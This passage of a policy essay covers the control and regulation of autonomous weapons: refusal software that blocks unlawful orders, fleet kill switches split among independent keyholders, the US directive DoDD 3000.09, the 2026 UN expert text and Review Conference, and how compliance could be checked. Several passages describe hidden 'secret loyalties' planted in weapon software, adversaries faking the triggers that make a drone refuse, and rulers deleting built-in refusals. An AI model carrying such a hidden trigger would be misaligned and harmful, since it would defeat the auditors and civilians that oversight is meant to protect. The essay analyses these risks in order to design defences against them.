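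One argument for putting more judgement on board is that it could let a drone refuse an order to fire on a crowd. To do that, the drone would need software that can recognise what the order means and who is in front of it, and that keeps working when the commander cuts every other link. People who oppose onboard decisions for the sake of civilians therefore have to consider that some of those decisions might protect civilians.

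The two positions are easier to reconcile if the software can only veto attacks. A person selects each target, and the program can block the attack but can't start one. Arkin's proposed ethical governor works in a similar way. If the program blocks a lawful attack by mistake, the harm is usually smaller than that of an unlawful killing, though it may not be in missile defence.

Critics reply that machines judge legality badly. As with tanks and tractors, false alarms outnumber correct detections when unlawful orders are rare. A program with the tank classifier's invented error rates would catch 95 percent of unlawful orders and wrongly refuse 2 percent of lawful ones. If it checked every order and one in 1,000 were unlawful, about 20 of every 21 refusals would be wrong. But if it checked only orders to fire on people inside the country, and half of those were unlawful, 98 percent of its refusals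 would be right. A program that checks only a narrow class of suspicious orders is therefore much more useful than a general legal adviser in every drone.

Judges often disagree about what is lawful. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had unlawfully taken control of California's National Guard to deal with protests in Los Angeles. A week later an appeals court found that he had probably acted lawfully. No program built to refuse unlawful orders could have satisfied both courts. That is a reason to limit refusal to flagrantly unlawful orders, such as orders to shoot people who are plainly unarmed, as the law already does for soldiers.

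A dishonest commander can also mislead the program by labelling protesters as armed terrorists or feeding it false reports. The same lies can fool human soldiers, but soldiers may recognise the street or know someone in the crowd.

A simpler rule would keep the weapon locked while it is inside its own country, unless a second authority released it. This avoids most of the legal judgement, and engineers can test a border check much more thoroughly than a program that interprets the law. The rule might suit the United States, which rarely expects to fight at home. It would not suit Ukraine, which has to fight an invader on its own territory and would need the weapons unlocked all the time.

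The other main objection is that refusal weakens command. A general can't plan an assault without knowing how many of the drones will take part. An enemy could also learn what makes the drones refuse and fake it, for example by painting ambulance markings on ammunition trucks. The Washington appeals court accepted a related concern when it upheld Anthropic's designation.

Armies already face this problem, since any soldier might refuse an order. Software has one advantage: testers can give it thousands of orders before a war and count its refusals. Nobody can test in advance how a battalion will respond to an order to shoot civilians. If the software refuses too often, the army can narrow its rule for refusing orders.

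Whoever can update a robot's software can delete its built-in refusal to carry out a massacre, and a ruler planning one would do so first. The refusal therefore protects people from their government only if the government can't change it alone.

### Dividing control

One way to prevent that is to divide control so that nobody can change the software or disable a whole fleet without the consent of others. How many should have to agree depends on whether it is worse to stop the fleet wrongly or to fail to stop it when a stop is justified. In this invented example, each of five keyholders has a 10 percent chance of trying to stop the fleet wrongly and, when a stop is justified, an 80 percent chance of being reachable and willing to stop it.

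| Who can stop the fleet | Chance of a wrongful stop | Chance of a justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder, acting alone | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of five | 41% | over 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree leads to fewer wrongful stops than relying on a single keyholder, and it blocks fewer justified ones. Requiring all five nearly eliminates wrongful stops but blocks two-thirds of justified ones, because a single absent or disloyal keyholder can prevent a stop. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key among five people so that any three can use it, while any two who combine their shares learn nothing about it.

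The calculation assumes that the keyholders act independently. If a president can dismiss and replace three of them, he controls the switch himself. The keyholders should therefore come from bodies that don't appoint one another, perhaps the courts, the legislature and the armed forces. Dividing the key will achieve little in a country where one party controls all of these bodies.

Divided control is also too slow for calling off a single attack, because the operator may have only seconds to act. It suits decisions that can take hours or days, such as installing new targeting software or releasing armed robots for use at home. Granting permission and withdrawing it can also require different numbers of people to agree. A country that fears a coup more than an invasion might require several bodies to approve the release of armed robots at home but let any one of them withdraw permission. A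 country under attack might reasonably do the reverse.

Plotters may try to bypass the keys instead of collecting them. They could declare an emergency in which the ordinary rules don't apply, so a law that provides for emergencies has to specify who can declare one and when it expires. They could also add a secret loyalty to the software before the keyholders approve it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend independent audits for this reason, but auditors can't try every possible trigger, which is the same difficulty the Pentagon has with Claude. Buying from several suppliers gives some protection if an audit fails, since a loyalty hidden in one company's drones need not exist in another's, unless both companies started from the same underlying model.

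## What do governments and treaties now require?

Apart from the rules on landmines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war covers them, and most states have accepted a duty to check that any new weapon is lawful before they use it. Each state does its own check and need not publish the result. Only national policies and a non-binding United Nations text set specific rules on whether a person must choose the target and whether someone must be able to stop the attack.

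### The American directive

The United States published the first detailed policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Many people believe that this directive, DoDD 3000.09, requires a human in the loop. A Pentagon official encouraged that belief in June 2026 by claiming that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

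The US Department of Defense's 2023 policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to authorize each attack, and officials can approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets with no further human action. A commander could exercise judgment before launch, for example by choosing an empty field and a short search time.

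Just Security reports that American diplomats described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's surroundings. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun and a drone over a town need different amounts of supervision. But Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not specify what level is appropriate or who decides.

The directive also requires only operator-supervised weapons to let someone end an attack that is already under way. Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions, and the controls must show them which actions it will perform by itself. For weapons outside the operator-supervised category, the main safeguard is the requirement to break off or request further input at the intended limits of time and area. A drone with no link can comply by ending its attack when its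 timer runs out. The commander sets these limits, and the directive sets no maximum.

The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, come closer to requiring a kill switch. They call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. They don't specify how quickly this must happen, or whether it must be possible when signals are jammed.

Designers must protect a weapon's controls from enemy use with cybersecurity and with anti-tamper mechanisms, which make the weapon harder to open or alter. The protection must match the harm that an intruder or an unintended attack could cause. Testers must also try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. If jamming cuts its link, the weapon must still keep to its limits of time and area, but the directive does not specify what else it should do.

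The directive also sets no maximum failure rate for target selection. American fuzes are allowed at most one safety failure in a million before arming, but a targeting system needs only enough testing to give "sufficient confidence". Under the directive, a senior official is to oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds, so a number may exist elsewhere.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before armed forces field them. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Several kinds of weapon are exempt.

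| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone whose operator picks every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles while an operator watches | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, under supervision |
| The same gun with nobody able to intervene | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
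| Drone that searches an area for tanks | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |
| Device that picks out vehicles and disables their electronics harmlessly | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |

A drone with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review only if its owner intends to use the autonomous mode. Commanders may not later modify the drone, or change how they use it, to avoid the review.

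An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Weekly retraining on new pictures of the same tanks probably wouldn't require a new review, but adding infantry to the list of targets surely would. The department itself decides which changes are large enough.

When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if one of the reviewing officials requests a waiver. The waiver covers only that step of the directive, so the weapon would still need testing and a legal review. American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers, which gives lawmakers a chance to object, but the public may never hear of them.

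It is hard to tell how much the review has restrained anyone. Human Rights Watch reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and that an official refused in 2023 to discuss individual weapons. The Pentagon may have developed nothing that needed review, or it may have defined its weapons in a way that exempted them. Just Security found no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, and no direct statement that it hadn't.

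Human Rights Watch mainly objects that the directive prohibits nothing. A weapon that seeks out and attacks people is allowed after a review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review. The directive also covers only the Department of Defense, so the CIA and the police can set their own rules.

The 2023 revision's definition of an "unintended engagement" covers force used against the wrong target and also unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. The group's worry that the revision narrowed the definition to leave out harm to bystanders is therefore a weaker criticism.

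### The revision that Trump ordered

The Pentagon may have replaced its 2023 directive. In Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update it, so the new version was due in early September.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth to warn against a rushed revision. He feared that weaker testing would lead to the deaths of American soldiers, allied troops and civilians in countries that host American forces. After such a death, the host country might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily tested weapon into attacking the wrong people, which could help the enemy far more than deceiving the weapon's classifier to protect a truck.

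Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it told allies when autonomous weapons entered their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon office working on these weapons, had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon and co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments on trust in AI, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons because soldiers don't want weapons that fail. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

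The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill, as it stood in June, would have forbidden the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. A law is harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. But the quoted phrase comes from the Pentagon's directive and is vague, so courts or later administrations could read a law that used it as permitting almost anything.

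### The text that experts agreed in September

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the landmine standard. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements" of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

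The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the resulting elements at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. They describe what an autonomous weapon is and affirm that the law of war applies to it. They require control and human judgement so that attacks comply with the law, and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. People must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Other elements deal with responsibility.

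Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", so the human role need not come at the moment of attack. A commander who limits a drone's search area in advance could therefore argue that the drone is under human control, much as under the American directive. Panama complained that the report gave no practical guidance on how to apply judgement and control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute.

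The American delegate, by contrast, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement, although the United States had objected to the word "control" for years and removed it from several places in its own directive. The United States may accept the word now because the new text gives states so many ways to meet the requirement.

An earlier draft by the same expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a clause on deactivating a weapon in time or making it self-destruct. The chair did not mention the clause when he presented the final version, but France did not list it among the missing elements, so it is unclear from their statements whether it survived. Even if it did, the elements are not binding and would be much less exact than the landmine rules, which set failure rates and deadlines in days.

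The draft described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target. This definition applies whether the computer that picks the target is inside the drone or on a lorry ten kilometres away. Just Security expects this to matter more in future, because networks of machines may share the work of finding and attacking targets. A rule limited to onboard decision-making would not cover such a network, even though a person might have no more say over its attacks than over those of a weapon that decides on board.

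### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that goes further than the experts' text. It would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restrict all others. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting autonomous attacks to "military objectives by nature".

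Under the law of war, some objects are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Others become lawful targets because of their use or location, such as a farm truck carrying ammunition. The Red Cross proposal would let a weapon choose tanks by itself but leave the decision to attack the truck to a person. This would protect civilian trucks, which a simple ban on targeting people would not. A drone that searched a city petrol station for propane tanks would clearly break the rule.

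The rule would stop armies from using autonomy against some of the targets for which they most want it. Ordinary trucks supply much of any front line, and an army whose signals were jammed would have to attack them with weapons controlled through cables or relays, or with weapons that steer themselves only on the final approach to a truck that a person has picked. The rule also would not protect civilians standing beside a tank, so the treaty would still need to limit where and when autonomous weapons could be used.

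The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply because every weapon is unpredictable to some extent, and a classifier's behaviour depends on what its sensors detect. Someone would have to decide how much testing is enough, such as whether 3,000 trials in one kind of weather show that a drone is predictable in another. Without such a threshold, each state could declare its own weapons predictable.

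The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that people supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Read strictly, this would rule out a drone without a communications link, unless a timer or boundary counts as deactivation.

### Where the main powers stand

The United States argues that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and that states should work out together how to follow it. It has long preferred voluntary commitments, but its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support, according to Human Rights Watch. In September 2026 its delegate suggested that states exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, saying this would build confidence and inform any future agreement.

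One argument for voluntary rules is that governments can adopt them quickly and revise them as technology changes. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. Military powers that would refuse to sign a treaty may also accept a voluntary rule. For example, more than fifty states support the 2023 political declaration on military AI, which the United States sponsored. Its measures include the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But a government can drop a voluntary commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The argument about changing technology also applies more to technical standards than to a ban on machines hunting people, which would mean the same thing whatever the software.

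Russia sees no convincing case for any new prohibition or restriction. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He or she also said that human control helps ensure the weapons comply with the law, but that each state should choose the form of control. Under that approach, a route programmed before launch might count as control. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, Russia has already used a weapon with no more control than that.

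In September, China said little beyond supporting further rules within the convention and asking for a mandate acceptable to everyone. At the same talks in 2018, it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them narrowly as weapons that cannot be stopped once started and can learn on their own beyond what people expected. China could support such a ban and give up almost nothing, because the ban would not cover weapons with a working off switch or most of the drones in this dispute, whose training ends before launch.

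France supports prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Its delegate was willing to start negotiations but would accept another mandate if others objected. The delegate listed subjects the experts had not finished, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The American delegate also wanted more work on when a modification should trigger a review. These reviews are very important for learned software because a single update can change which objects the weapon attacks.

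### A large vote and a weak mandate

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for negotiations on an agreement. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports the figure from a Red Cross statement. The vote shows that most states want rules, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't oblige anyone to negotiate.

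Fewer states supported more specific steps. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, over 70 states were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. Of these, 66 were parties to the convention, barely half of the total. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed such negotiations before the convention's Review Conference, held every five years. Campaigners wanted the conference to allow just one year to finish a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

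The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an agreement, according to the Associated Press report in Mint, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend that the result become a binding protocol, but the parties would have to agree to that by consensus.

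Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Both accounts can be true, because under consensus one state can block negotiations while others that share its view stay quiet.

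Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The experts now have to produce an agreement instead of a list of its possible elements, which is some progress. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026, and the states that opposed one in November can oppose it again in 2028.

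Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s, after the convention produced limits on mines but no ban. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty gained more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they fear an invasion. South Africa supports negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. A treaty without the main producers of autonomous weapons wouldn't bind them, though it might shame them or discourage their customers.

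### Could anyone check that states comply?

Arms control usually works by counting weapons. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, and satellites can photograph the silos. Autonomous weapons can't be counted this way, because the owner of a drone like Anduril's Altius can switch it from semi-autonomous to autonomous by changing a setting.

Suppose inspectors examine the software of 300 drones chosen at random from a fleet of 10,000 and find no forbidden mode. By the rule used for weapons tests, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the fleet has one. But an update the next morning could add the mode to all 10,000. A state would also have to show foreigners the code that picks its targets, which would help them deceive it.

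Wreckage gives investigators some evidence after an attack, as it did in Zaporizhzhia. But even a drone with no antenna or cable may not have chosen its own target, because a person could have picked a particular building before launch.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep sealed records of each attack, including what the operator saw and did. The state would calculate a short code, called a hash, from each record and immediately deposit it with an outside body. The hash reveals nothing about the attack, but changing one character of the record produces a different hash. If somebody later questioned the attack, the state would have to hand over a record that matched the deposited hash.

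This would make it very hard to invent an operator's decision after an attack. It wouldn't stop a state from preparing a false record beforehand or denying that the weapon was its own. It also wouldn't show whether the operator had thought about the target or merely clicked. A drone without a link can record only human decisions made before contact ended, so the scheme works best for weapons that stay in contact with their operators, which cause the least concern.

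A rule about when a weapon must stop would be somewhat easier to check than a rule about how it chooses targets. Inspectors could take a drone at random, cut its link on a test range and see whether it broke off after the agreed time, without reading its targeting code. A timer built into the hardware would be harder to change overnight than a software setting, and inspectors could compare it with timers in captured drones. Breaking a ban on targeting people also leaves more evidence than breaking a requirement for human judgement, since software that looks for infantry has to contain some means of recognising them.

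Treaties without inspections sometimes work. In 1995, states agreed under the same convention to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban has no inspection system, yet no army is known to have fielded such lasers on a large scale. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons also lacks inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for nearly two decades with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Blinding lasers offered armies little that other weapons didn't, whereas Soviet leaders thought biological weapons were worth the risk of getting caught. A government that believes onboard target selection could decide a war in which communications are heavily jammed has a similar reason to cheat, and it could hide the evidence in a software update.
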